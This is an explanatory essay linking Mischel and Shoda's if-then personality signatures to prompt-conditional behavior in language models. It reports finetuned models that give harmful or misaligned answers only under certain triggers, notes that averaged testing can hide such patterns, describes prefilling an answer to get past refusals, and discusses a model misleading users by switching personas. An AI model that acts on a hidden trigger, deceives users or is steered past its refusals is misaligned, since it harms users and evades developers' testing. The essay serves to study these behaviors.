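# If-Then Behavioral Signatures and Prompt-Conditional Dispositions in Language Models

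## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models answer differently when the wording of a question changes, sometimes in ways their developers didn't intend. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Afterwards, the model gave harmful replies 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a matched question that didn't mention fishing.

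Does that difference belong to the model or to the question? Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for about a century. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that a person's stable pattern of "if this situation, then that behavior" is part of their personality, and that researchers lose something essential when they average it away. An if-then signature is a pattern of this kind that recurs when measured again and distinguishes its bearer from others. For example, a child would have one if, week after week, he was mild with other children but lashed out whenever an adult scolded him. It is harder to say whether a language model can have one too, and asking that question precisely requires some definitions.

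### Weights, prompts and sampling

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights, typically billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model gets better at producing the text in its training data.

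In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents to find out what people mean by "model". They propose that an AI model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those weights. They define an AI system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

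Finetuning is additional training, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. The GPT-4o finetuned with the recipes was therefore, strictly speaking, a different model from the one OpenAI released. After training, the weights stay fixed, however many questions the model is asked. If a chatbot seems to remember something from earlier in a conversation, that is usually because the text it receives still includes that part.

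That text is the prompt, which is everything the model gets as input before it produces an answer. In a chat product, the prompt normally includes both the user's message and a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. The instructions might be to keep answers brief or to discuss only train tickets. A behavior is prompt-conditional when a model shows it under some prompts and not under others. Since the model's weights are the same throughout, only the prompt and chance can explain why the answers differ.

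Luck comes in because the program usually draws the next token at random, according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance there is in the draw. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the favorite comes up 88% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 98% of the time, at 2 only 73%, and as the temperature approaches zero the favorite wins practically always.

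The same weights and the same prompt can yield a harmless answer on one draw and a harmful one on the next. A model's behavior under a prompt is therefore best thought of as a rate, and estimating a rate takes many draws. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1. The plain question produced no harmful answers, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, on the usual 95% bound. Repeated sampling is nonetheless an advantage over psychology, where researchers cannot return a child to exactly the same state and repeat the scolding.

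### What a disposition is

In philosophy, a disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. The stock example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus and shattering is the manifestation. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, matches these to the two parts of a conditional sentence, where the "if" part identifies the stimulus and the "then" part identifies the manifestation. Mumford also gives a general test for whether something is a disposition, which is that its manifestation need not occur. A glass that is never struck is still fragile, because of some persisting state of the glass.

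Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, wrote out the simplest definition along these lines. A thing x has, at time t, the disposition to respond with r to stimulus s exactly when the following is true: were x to undergo s at t, x would respond with r. Besides fragile things, Lewis mentions an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked, so the same form of words stretches from glassware to character. (Lewis stated the definition in order to reject it, on the strength of some awkward counterexamples, and Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, leaves the stimulus out of the definition altogether. It is still good enough to start with.)

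For the finetuned GPT-4o, the stimulus would be a prompt that mentions fishing, and the manifestation would be a harmful answer. The disposition has to be treated as probabilistic, because the model gives harmful answers to such prompts only some of the time. Although the stimulus comes from outside the model, the disposition still belongs to the model, just as fragility belongs to the glass and not to the hammer that breaks it.

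The Stanford Encyclopedia also distinguishes between conventional and canonical disposition terms. A conventional term, such as "fragile", leaves the stimulus unstated, while a canonical one, such as "disposed to break in response to being struck", states both the stimulus and the manifestation. Most words for character are conventional. "Friendly" and "honest" do not specify when or toward whom, and neither does "misaligned", the usual word in AI safety for a model whose conduct goes against what its developers or users intend. "Gives harmful answers when the prompt mentions fishing" is closer to canonical. Much of the dispute in psychology was about whether one-word descriptions could be trusted when they left out the situation.

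### The person-situation debate

Trait psychologists took the one-word descriptions seriously. In the simplest form of their view, as Mischel and Shoda describe it, a person with a more conscientious disposition will behave more conscientiously, and variation between situations is irrelevant to personality. The view allows behavior to change with circumstances, since nearly everyone is more cheerful at a party than at a funeral. But people's ranking relative to one another should hold steady, so someone who is friendlier than most in the dining hall should also be friendlier than most on the playground.

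Researchers measured this by scoring each person in a group on their behavior in two situations, then correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores in one situation perfectly predicted scores in the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that behavior in the dining hall had no linear relationship to behavior on the playground. Early studies by Hartshorne and May (1928) and Newcomb (1929), both cited by Mischel and Shoda, found much less consistency than the trait view had led people to expect.

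Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed the evidence and found that correlations between personality measures and behavior, or between behavior in different situations, rarely exceeded .30 to .40. A correlation of .30 means that one measure accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other, and Mischel concluded that the notion of traits as broad dispositions was untenable. The book largely set off the person-situation debate, which W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* reduces to whether the person or the situation matters more for what people do. Funder (2009) credited Mischel's book with recasting the argument about consistency in terms of correlation coefficients, and thereby opening the way to a more realistic view of what personality assessment can achieve.

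A weak effect of persons does not by itself show that situations have a strong effect. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer took the results of well-known situational experiments and converted them into correlations. The experiments included Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter instructed people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. The correlations for situations were also around .30 to .40.

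Trait theorists also had a more constructive reply, which was to average. One observation of one child on one afternoon carries a lot of accident, and Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that consistency goes up considerably when researchers aggregate behavior over many occasions. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had possessed since early in the century, predicts by how much. If behavior in single situations correlates at r on average, then two averages, each taken over k comparable situations, should correlate at

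R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is only .20, averages over 10 situations correlate at .71, and averages over 30 situations at .88. Averaging doesn't help if r is exactly zero, so it mattered a great deal to the trait side that the coefficients were, in Mischel and Shoda's phrase, "typically low but nonzero". People do have stable differences in how friendly or conscientious they are overall.

Mischel and Shoda accept all of this and call the approach extremely useful for many goals, but they object that averaging discards how a person's behavior varies between situations. A child who is aggressive with other children and meek with adults can have the same average as a child who is the reverse, so the averages alone would not distinguish them. Mischel and Shoda compare this to meteorology. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist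 who studied only such long-run trends would give up on predicting particular weather and would learn less about the atmospheric processes behind it. The variation that averaging removes could have been only noise, but Mischel and Shoda could check this using observations of children at a summer camp.

Averaging a language model's answers to one prompt evens out random variation and gives an estimate of how often it behaves a certain way on that prompt. Averaging across different prompts also hides the differences between them. Suppose one question in a hundred mentioned fishing, and the finetuned GPT-4o answered those questions harmfully 8.7% of the time and all others harmlessly. Its overall rate of harmful answers would be under 0.1%. A tester who had only that figure might well pass the model, and could not tell that the harmful answers were linked to fishing.

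### Two places to put the conditional

One answer to the opening question is that the conditional belongs to the model. The finetuned GPT-4o would have its fishing pattern even if no user ever mentioned a boat, just as the glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard. It would have the pattern because of how the recipes changed its weights. Dubiński and colleagues lean toward this answer when they suggest that models learn "conditional personas", where a persona is the character a model presents in a conversation.

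Another of their experiments provides similar evidence. They finetuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on code with security flaws, under a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. When they later gave it an innocent system prompt, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it produced misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The original GPT-4.1 did not do so under the same system prompt, so the difference must come from the training.

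The rival answer attributes the behavior to the prompt. A language model can continue almost any kind of text, and it will talk like a pirate or a tax lawyer when prompted to. If an operator uses the system prompt to request insults, the insults seem to reflect the operator more than the model.

A court in China reasoned somewhat like this in the case of AlienChat, an application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court put the fault with the developer of the system and not with the underlying model, because components at the system level had elicited the behavior. (Legal fault is one thing and the location of a disposition another. The court's finding would be compatible with a model that needed very little eliciting.)

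Lewis's simple definition cannot decide between these answers, because it counts whatever a model would do in response to a prompt, or would do at some rate, as a disposition of the model. Every model therefore has a disposition for every prompt, including the disposition to talk like a pirate on request. Practically all chat models share that one, so it would be strange to count it as part of any particular model's character. The prompt view explains well what all models do when given the same words, but it explains little about how they differ.

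Stronger evidence would show that the pattern recurs on a second measurement, with new questions that share the relevant feature, and that different models show different patterns when given the same prompts. Personality psychologists already know how to collect this kind of evidence. If every model gave harmful answers when fishing came up, or if this model did so only with one exact wording, the explanation would more likely lie in the prompt.

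## How Mischel and Shoda found and explained stable if-then patterns

In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb tried to measure how introverted or extraverted 51 boys were at a summer camp. He followed them through 21 situations and kept daily records of behavior such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the correlation between situations averaged about .14, which shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually became a social psychologist instead.

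The boys' variation across situations may have been mostly noise, or each boy may have had his own pattern that he would have repeated the following week. Newcomb's correlations can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare the boys' rankings in different situations. Each boy could repeat his own pattern exactly even if those rankings differed completely.

To find out, researchers had to observe the same people in the same kinds of situations at least twice. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright did this at another summer camp, more than half a century after Newcomb's study, and published the main results in 1994.

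### The summer-camp study

Mischel describes the residential camp as a treatment program for children with behavior problems, particularly with aggression and self-regulation. The children were 7 to 13 years old. Over six weeks, trained observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behavior such as verbal aggression, compliance, whining and friendly talk.

The researchers first had to decide what would count as a situation. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as woodworking, arithmetic tests, the dining hall or the playground. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations and object that findings about them don't generalize. Knowing that a boy is reliably aggressive during woodworking does little to help a teacher predict what he'll do in a school without a workshop. An hour of woodworking can also include many different events. Another child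 might tease the boy, and a counselor might praise him. These events are what he is likely to react to, and they can just as well happen in the dining hall.

Shoda and his colleagues therefore looked for psychological features, the aspects of a situation that matter to the person responding. To find them, they asked children and staff at the camp to describe particular children as fully as they could. People often qualified their descriptions with phrases like "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers grouped these phrases statistically and found two main features, which were whether the interaction was positive or negative and whether the other person was a child or an adult counselor.

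They then chose five situations that combined these features, happened often and were easy for an observer to recognize:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child time out, which meant exclusion from the group's activity for a while
- another child made friendly contact
- an adult praised the child

Mischel and Shoda point out that if the features used to define situations matter to the researcher but not to the people observed, there is no reason to expect a stable pattern. A null result could then have meant either that the children had no signatures or that the researchers had classified the situations in the wrong way.

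### Why a pure trait theory predicts zero

Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. If the researchers had plotted how often each child was aggressive in each situation, nearly every child would have shown the same peak at teasing, week after week. The profiles would have looked very stable, but the stability would have reflected how children in general behave.

The researchers removed this shared pattern by standardizing the scores within each situation. A score of 0 means the child matched the camp average for that situation, and a score of 1 means he was one standard deviation above it. Suppose children respond to teasing with verbal aggression 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A child who does so 50% of the time gets a score of 2. If he also responds to praise with verbal aggression 5% of the time, and that is the average,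 he gets a score of 0 for praise. The resulting profile shows only how he differs from the other children in each situation.

The simplest trait theory makes a definite prediction about these profiles. It treats the behavior of child p in situation s as a sum of three parts,

xₚₛ = mₛ + tₚ + eₚₛ

where mₛ is the typical level for the situation, tₚ is the child's trait and eₚₛ is random error. Standardizing removes mₛ. The researchers then split the observations of each child into two sets that didn't overlap, drew one profile from each set, and took the correlation between the two as the child's profile stability. This correlation is unaffected by tₚ, because adding the same amount to every point moves a profile up or down without changing its shape. Only the errors are left, and errors in one set of observations have nothing to do with errors in the other. Some children would get positive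 correlations by luck and others negative ones, but the mean should be zero.

### What the profiles looked like

The means were above zero. Mischel and Shoda report them for all five situations and also for the three negative ones alone:

| Behavior | Mean stability, five situations | Mean stability, three negative situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
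| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | could not be computed | .32 |

(There is no figure for physical aggression across all five situations because only one child, in the entire summer, became physically aggressive after an adult's praise.)

Using only the three negative situations is a harder test. With all five, a child could have a stable profile just by reacting unusually to unpleasant events as a group. With only the negative ones, he would have to react differently to, say, a warning and time out, in a way that set him apart from other children. Mischel and Shoda describe the stability in this test as essentially as high as before. That is true of verbal aggression and compliance, but the pattern for whining almost disappeared.

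One child in the study, Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when another child made friendly contact. Child 28 was most verbally aggressive, relative to the other children, when another child made friendly contact, and not especially so when warned. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. A counselor who knew only that both children were verbally aggressive would miss that Child 9 had trouble with discipline and Child 28 with friendliness.

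The children's rankings were about as inconsistent as Newcomb would have expected. Mischel says that aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict aggression in another. This is compatible with each child having a stable pattern. Shoda had shown in his 1990 doctoral thesis that the more distinctive and stable people's profiles are, the less consistent their rankings can be. For example, if Child 9 and Child 28 keep to their own patterns, they will swap places in the ranking as the situation changes.

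Observers at the camp seem to have noticed the patterns. They judged how well each child fitted a type, such as "friendly", "withdrawn" or "aggressive", and their judgments were related to the shape of the child's profile as well as to the average level of the behavior.

### Students who thought they were consistent

Most people feel that they and their friends have consistent personalities. In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that this intuition is right about some people. They suggested that a trait like conscientiousness might not apply to everyone, and that researchers missed the consistent people by averaging them with the rest. If so, people who describe themselves as consistent on a trait should show that consistency across situations.

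Mischel and Philip Peake tested the idea in a study of 63 students at Carleton College, published in 1982. They first asked other undergraduates which behaviors and settings were relevant to being conscientious at college. They then recorded such behavior repeatedly over a semester, in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who saw themselves as consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than students who saw themselves as variable, but they were steadier over time within the same type of situation.

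For their 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda went back to the data and computed profile stability. It averaged close to .5 among students who saw themselves as consistent and was trivial among the others. Mischel and Shoda conclude that the intuition of consistency reflects a stable pattern of variation and is not an illusion. For example, a student who always hands in essays on time and always leaves the dormitory kitchen in a mess might feel, with some justification, that this is what she is like.

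The reanalysis largely restates, in terms of profiles, the steadiness over time that Mischel and Peake had already found. If a student behaves the same way in the library each time and the same way in the dormitory each time, the difference between the two will also tend to recur. Mischel makes this inference himself when he explains why the Carleton findings led him to look for stable profiles. The reanalysis also divides only 63 people into two groups, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

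### The cognitive-affective personality system

A stable profile doesn't explain why Child 28 lashes out at children who want to be friends. To explain such patterns, Mischel and Shoda proposed that a system inside each person, the cognitive-affective personality system (CAPS), turns situations into behavior.

The process starts with the features of a situation, which can be external, such as a partner's criticism, or internal, such as a sad mood or an imagined quarrel. The person then encodes these features by placing them in a category that is meaningful to them. For example, when milk spills on a teenager in a cafeteria line, he might encode it as an accident or as teasing, and much of what happens next depends on how he encodes it.

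Encodings are one of five kinds of mental units in the theory. Mischel and Shoda illustrate how the units work together with a patient who is waiting for the results of medical tests:

- Encodings are categories for oneself, other people and events. The patient encodes the situation as a threat to her health.
- Expectancies and beliefs concern the social world, the likely outcomes of behavior and one's own ability to act. She believes that the situation is beyond her control, and she expects bad news.
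- Affects are feelings and emotions, including their physical side. She is anxious.
- Goals and values are the outcomes and projects that a person cares about, or wants to avoid. Here, her health is presumably among them.
- Competencies and self-regulatory plans are what a person is able to do, together with strategies for doing it. Her expectations and her anxiety activate defensive plans, and these produce her behavior.

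The units also raise or lower one another's activation, and these links can form loops. The patient's anxiety leads her to look for more signs of danger, which strengthens her sense of threat and makes her more anxious. Behavior also feeds back into the process by changing the situations people meet next.

On this theory, people differ in how easily particular thoughts and feelings come to them. Some people, for example, are quick to see an ambiguous remark as an insult. People also differ in how their thoughts and feelings are connected. Mischel and Shoda imagine a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks others are ignoring her, and a man who is happier when left alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. Only she will be irritated in a place where people rarely start conversations, and only he will be irritated in a chatty one, but their average irritability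 could be identical.

Research by Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman on people who are highly sensitive to rejection provides another example. When a rejection-sensitive man's partner pays attention to someone else, he may think that she doesn't love him. That thought leads him to expect abandonment, then to become angry, and then to behave in controlling or even violent ways. The same man may be unusually attentive and romantic at the start of a relationship, or when he is about to lose his partner. Mischel and Shoda argue that both sides of him are equally genuine, because the same system produces both in response to different features of the situation.

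This answer depends on the difference between the system's structure and its state. The structure is how the units are linked, and it stays much the same unless learning, development or biochemical changes alter it. The state is the pattern of activation at a given moment, which changes readily when the situation changes or the person comes to see it differently. Mischel and Shoda locate dispositions in the structure, so the rejection-sensitive man keeps his disposition while he is calm, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it.

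A person's state never repeats exactly. Someone who meets the same colleague in the same office will have somewhat different thoughts and a somewhat different mood each time. Because behavior depends on both the state and the situation, an observer who knows only the situation can't predict behavior perfectly, and even a perfectly stable structure will produce somewhat noisy profiles.

Mischel and Shoda describe their theory at a psychological level. The links between its units are functional relations, such as one thought tending to bring on a certain feeling, and are not meant to represent physical connections in the brain. Two separate units could correspond to different patterns of activity in the same brain cells.

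### A simulation with 100 artificial people

Mischel and Shoda simulated such a system on a computer to show that it would produce signatures. The simulated world had six possible features and 15 situations, one for every pair of features. Each of the 100 simulated people had four internal units, which stood for thoughts and feelings, and a fifth unit for a behavior that the researchers labeled friendly.

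The people differed only in their connection weights, which the program drew at random once per person and then left fixed. Each internal unit added up the weights from whichever two features were present. If the total was positive, the unit switched on, and otherwise it stayed off. The units that were on then passed their own positive or negative weights to the friendly behavior, and the program added some random noise. (This is a very small neural network with fixed weights, as a language model is a very large one.)

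Mischel and Shoda printed the weights for one artificial person, so her behavior can be calculated. When features 4 and 5 are present, the totals for her four units are −0.47, 1.18, 0.87 and 1.04. The last three units switch on and contribute −0.56, 1.07 and 0.55 to friendly behavior, for a total of 1.06. If feature 6 replaces feature 4, the third unit's total drops to −0.02, so that unit switches off and its contribution of 1.07 disappears. Her friendly behavior then falls from clearly friendly to neutral, at −0.01, although her weights have not changed.

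The researchers put everyone through the 15 situations twice and correlated each person's two profiles. Profile stability averaged .66, and 90 of the 100 people had values above .20. Stability varied considerably, as at the real camp. Among six people whose profiles Mischel and Shoda show, it ranged from .13 to .88.

The high average isn't strong evidence for the theory. The researchers built stable weights into the program, which guaranteed stable profiles, and they acknowledge that the size of the coefficients depends on how much noise they added. More surprisingly, some of the artificial people were friendlier than others on average, even though the program contained no unit for general friendliness. These averages arose from the same weights as the patterns. So the stable differences in average behavior that trait psychologists had documented do not, on their own, show that people have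 an internal counterpart to a trait.

### Objections and later tests

The camp study's most obvious weakness is how few situations it used. A correlation across five points is very unstable and must exceed about .88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Child 9's .89 barely passes, and Child 28's .49 falls far short. Correlations across three points are even less stable. The study therefore gives good evidence that the children had stable profiles on average, because chance variation evens out over the group, but much weaker evidence about any particular child.

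A trait theorist could also drop the simplest version of the theory and explain the stable profiles with a single trait whose effect depends on the situation. Suppose aggressiveness has a large effect when someone teases a child and hardly any when someone praises a child. Aggressive children would then always be far above the norm for teasing, unaggressive children would always be far below it, and both groups would be near the norm for praise. Both would have stable profiles, so the mean stability would be above zero even though the children differed in only one respect. This explanation doesn't easily account for Child 9 and Child 28, who both had raised levels of verbal aggression but peaked in different situations. However, the researchers picked these two as illustrations, and the group means alone can't rule the explanation out.

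Later research with many more situations addresses both problems. In Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, 622 people responded to 62 pictures and another 818 to 62 first-person videos. The study measured the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) both as lasting traits and as momentary states. People differed a great deal in which situations brought out which states. The effect of a trait also varied from situation to situation, as the single-trait explanation requires, but this variation was smaller. So that explanation seems to be correct but to leave much of the difference between people unexplained.

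(The statistical name for such differences is person × situation interaction, which *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016) defines as differences between people's profiles of responses across the same situations. It is the same idea as the camp profiles, approached from the side of variance.)

Pictures and videos on a screen are very different from six weeks at a camp. Even a large interaction on one occasion wouldn't show that the pattern recurs, as a signature must.

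The camp coefficients are modest. The highest across all five situations was .47, which is a little awkward for Mischel because he had used low correlations as evidence against broad traits. But the trait theory he criticized required high correlations between situations, whereas the simplest trait theory implied a mean profile stability of exactly zero, so any reliable positive value counts against it. The coefficients also compare one half of the data with the other, so they understate the reliability of a profile based on all the observations. The Spearman-Brown formula, which trait psychologists used in their own defense, puts that reliability at roughly .64 for verbal aggression, assuming that the halves are comparable. For prosocial talk it would be only about .32, so a description of a child's pattern of friendly talk would still mostly reflect noise.

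These results also may not apply to people in general, since the children were at the camp because of problems with aggression and self-control. Researchers have since studied if-then patterns in everyday life, usually by measuring contingencies, or how strongly a person's state changes as some characteristic of the situation changes. An editorial on the field, *Dynamic Personality Science. Integrating between-Person Stability and within-Person Change*, gives the example of task-contingent conscientiousness, the degree to which someone becomes more conscientious as a task becomes more demanding. It presents such measures as a way to put the signatures of CAPS into practice.

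*Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of the patterns' basic properties. It combined five studies, with 952 participants and 32,052 assessments from daily life. People's contingencies varied substantially, but their average reliability was only .47, and their average stability over a short period was .43. The stability figure comes from a statistical model meant to separate lasting differences from measurement error, so noisy measurement is probably not the only reason it is low. The patterns therefore exist outside the camp, but they seem to shift noticeably even over short periods. These shifts need explaining under a theory in which the underlying structure stays fixed unless something changes it, although the theory does allow for learning.

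Another difficulty in studies of daily life is that no two people live in the same situations. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, separate what people encounter (contact) from how they interpret it (construal). Two commuters in the same traffic jam have the same contact, but one may feel trapped while the other enjoys the music. If one of them also spends far more time in traffic, a diary study will mix this difference in contact with the difference in construal.

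The camp study could have this problem too. Observers recorded "friendly contact from another child" for everyone, but children might well have approached Child 28 more warily than they approached others, or at worse moments. Part of the pattern would then come from how other children treated Child 28. This fits Mischel and Shoda's view that people help to create their own situations. They note that some children at a camp live in a world where everything happens to them, and others in one where very little does. But it makes it harder to attribute a given profile only to the child's way of responding.

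Bauditz and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 189 people took part in six weekly online group discussions with a standard format, which kept the situations they encountered roughly constant. The second followed 1,596 people in their daily lives. In both, people's states varied with how they perceived the situation, and the links were small to medium in size. Because the links appeared even when the situations hardly varied, the researchers conclude that construal is the main driver. This fits CAPS, in which encoding comes first. In daily life, though, some links became stronger, weaker or even reversed depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. These features of a situation therefore still carry some information that people's perceptions leave out.

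The least certain point is whether signatures help to predict anything that average levels don't. Kuper and colleagues found in 2022 that contingencies were only weakly and inconsistently related to people's average states and self-reported traits. This suggests that contingencies contain information that the averages lack, as Mischel and Shoda had argued. But contingencies were just as weakly related to self-reported happiness, so it isn't clear how useful the extra information is. In the 2024 experiments, specific combinations of a trait and a situation characteristic also had very small effects, so researchers could see that people reacted differently but could seldom predict how a given person would react.

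A child's average is probably the better guide to how aggressive the child will be over a whole summer. But a counselor who is about to encourage another child to make friends with Child 28 needs to know how Child 28 reacts when a peer makes a friendly approach, and the average would hide that.

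## What counts as the person, the situation and the behavior in a language model

A language model has no body to separate the person from the situation, as Child 28 had at the summer camp, and the text that gives the model a character arrives in the same prompt as the text the character responds to. Anyone looking for signatures in a model therefore has to decide what to count as the person.

### The model as a conditional distribution

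Given a prompt, or context, c, a model assigns a probability to every possible response r. The usual notation is p(r | c; θ), where θ stands for the weights and the bar means "given". Because the model produces one token at a time, this probability is a product:

p(r | c; θ) = p(r₁ | c; θ) × p(r₂ | c, r₁; θ) × p(r₃ | c, r₁, r₂; θ) × …

To measure a behavior, a researcher also needs a scoring rule b, which might give 1 to a rude response and 0 to any other. The rate of rudeness in context c is then

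B(c; θ) = Σᵣ p(r | c; θ) b(r)

In practice, the researcher estimates this from a sample of responses. The rates for several contexts make up a situation-behavior profile.

The simplest way to apply Mischel and Shoda's terms is to treat the weights as the structure of the person, since both stay the same across situations and change through learning. The context is then the situation, the activations that the model computes from it are the state, and the scored response is the behavior. The psychological features are the aspects of the context that change how often the behavior occurs. For the GPT-4o finetuned on poisonous recipes, a mention of fishing is one such feature. A label like "customer service chat" is more like the camp's woodworking hour, since it covers thanks, complaints and threats alike.

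Once the model has produced r₁, though, that token becomes part of what the model responds to. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a common way to exploit this. If someone fills in the start of the model's answer with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model will often go on to help, even with a request it would normally refuse. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The weights produce this text, which then becomes input to the answer, so a researcher could reasonably count it as behavior or as part of the state.

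### Moving the boundary

In a chat product, the context has at least three parts: the system prompt s, the conversation so far h, and the user's new message u. The full distribution over responses r is p(r | s, h, u; θ), and deciding what counts as the person means deciding which of these terms to hold fixed.

Suppose an operator writes the system prompt "You are a blunt editor. Never soften a criticism." Users then send in poems and business plans, and a researcher counts how often the model criticizes them bluntly. The numbers here are invented:

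| System prompt | Poem | Business plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Blunt editor | 90% | 60% |

If the person is the weights, all four cells are situations, and the instruction to be blunt is part of the situation in the bottom row. This person's most striking feature is that it becomes blunter when told to, as nearly every chat model does.

If the person is the weights plus the system prompt, the top and bottom rows are complete profiles of two different individuals. The one in the bottom row is harder on poems than on business plans, and the one in the top row shows the opposite pattern. The numbers in the table are the same, but the instruction now counts as part of the person.

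A third candidate is the default assistant persona, the character that appears when nobody asks for a different one. The instruction may be part of the assistant's situation, if the assistant is playing an editor because the operator asked it to. Or the instruction may have replaced the assistant with another character, in which case the bottom row is not evidence about the assistant.

Finally, the person could be a single conversation. Then s and h are both fixed, and only the next message counts as a situation. The instruction to be blunt and everything the user has said since count as part of the person, a bit like an upbringing.

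### The weights as performer or genome

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made an early argument about these candidates in 2023, when they described language models as role-playing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes the broader view to which this argument belongs. On this view, a model can generate characters such as a knowledgeable physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt. The characters have recognizable traits but last only as long as the text requires them, while the model itself is not much like a person.

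The philosopher David Chalmers also denies that we are talking to the model. Beckmann and Butlin list his three reasons: a model is an abstract object that doesn't have to be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies wildly between contexts. These reasons have less force if we only want to find what has the signature. Mischel and Shoda's structure also stays fixed while behavior varies. The more serious worry is that other models might vary in the same ways, as they do when told to talk like a pirate.

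A related idea is that the weights resemble a genome or a temperament. Identical twins share their DNA but develop different personalities. Similarly, the weights might make some personalities more likely than others, while an actual personality would form only over a long period of use, so two long-running assistants with the same weights could differ. A test with short prompts would then measure what kinds of personality the weights can easily support. But unlike a genome, the weights take a direct part in a conversation. The model uses them to compute every token, which makes them more like a brain.

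### Character written into the prompt

Counting the system prompt as part of the person is useful in practice because users of a product normally interact with the weights and the prompt together. This combination is also close to what Sun and colleagues call an AI system, as opposed to a model.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, go further and write almost the whole person as text. They wanted language models to stand in for participants in psychology experiments, so they built a version of CAPS from three separate calls to the same model:

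1. The first call reads a participant's profile, without seeing the experiment, and produces five trait scores and a list of if-then rules. One example is that a risk of betrayal reduces cooperation under uncertainty, with a strength of 0.7.
2. The second call combines these with the situation to produce a temporary state, which includes scores for trust and arousal.
3. The third call sees only that state and the task, and makes the decision.

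They tested this on reconstructions of two families of classic studies, using four language models, and report that the results matched human data better overall than when they gave the models only demographic details or a life story. They compared group results such as choice rates, so the test doesn't show that the method captures particular people. It also doesn't reveal a signature of the model's own, since the same weights simulate every participant. Still, it is a working example of putting the person's stable structure in the prompt and using the weights only to carry it out.

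### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give the default persona a more central place. They start from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from sources such as books and web forums. A model of a character's beliefs and aims helps predict what the character will do next, so the language model learns to simulate many kinds of people. Post-training, which turns the language model into a chatbot, then refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Chatbot users mainly interact with this character.

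More formally, the persona selection model is a claim about probabilities. Pre-training produces a distribution over personas. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant, making personas that would have given that answer more likely and the others less likely. What remains is still a distribution, and the prompt narrows it further. One way to write this is as a mixture,

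p(r | c; θ) = Σₖ P(k | c; θ) × p(r | c, k; θ)

where k stands for a persona. The first factor is the chance that the context brings out that persona, and the second is how the persona then responds.

Under the formula, an if-then pattern could arise in two ways. A persona might itself respond differently to poems and to business plans, or the context might change which persona appears. In the second case, the weights can have an if-then pattern even if no persona does. For example, suppose the usual assistant is blunt 10% of the time and a harsher persona 90% of the time, whatever the subject. If poems raise the chance of the harsher persona from 0 to 25%, the rate of bluntness rises from 10% to 30%.

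Marks and colleagues give a similar example about deception. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would mislead people without simulating a dishonest character. Someone who studied only the personas would miss this pattern, because it comes from the switching between them.

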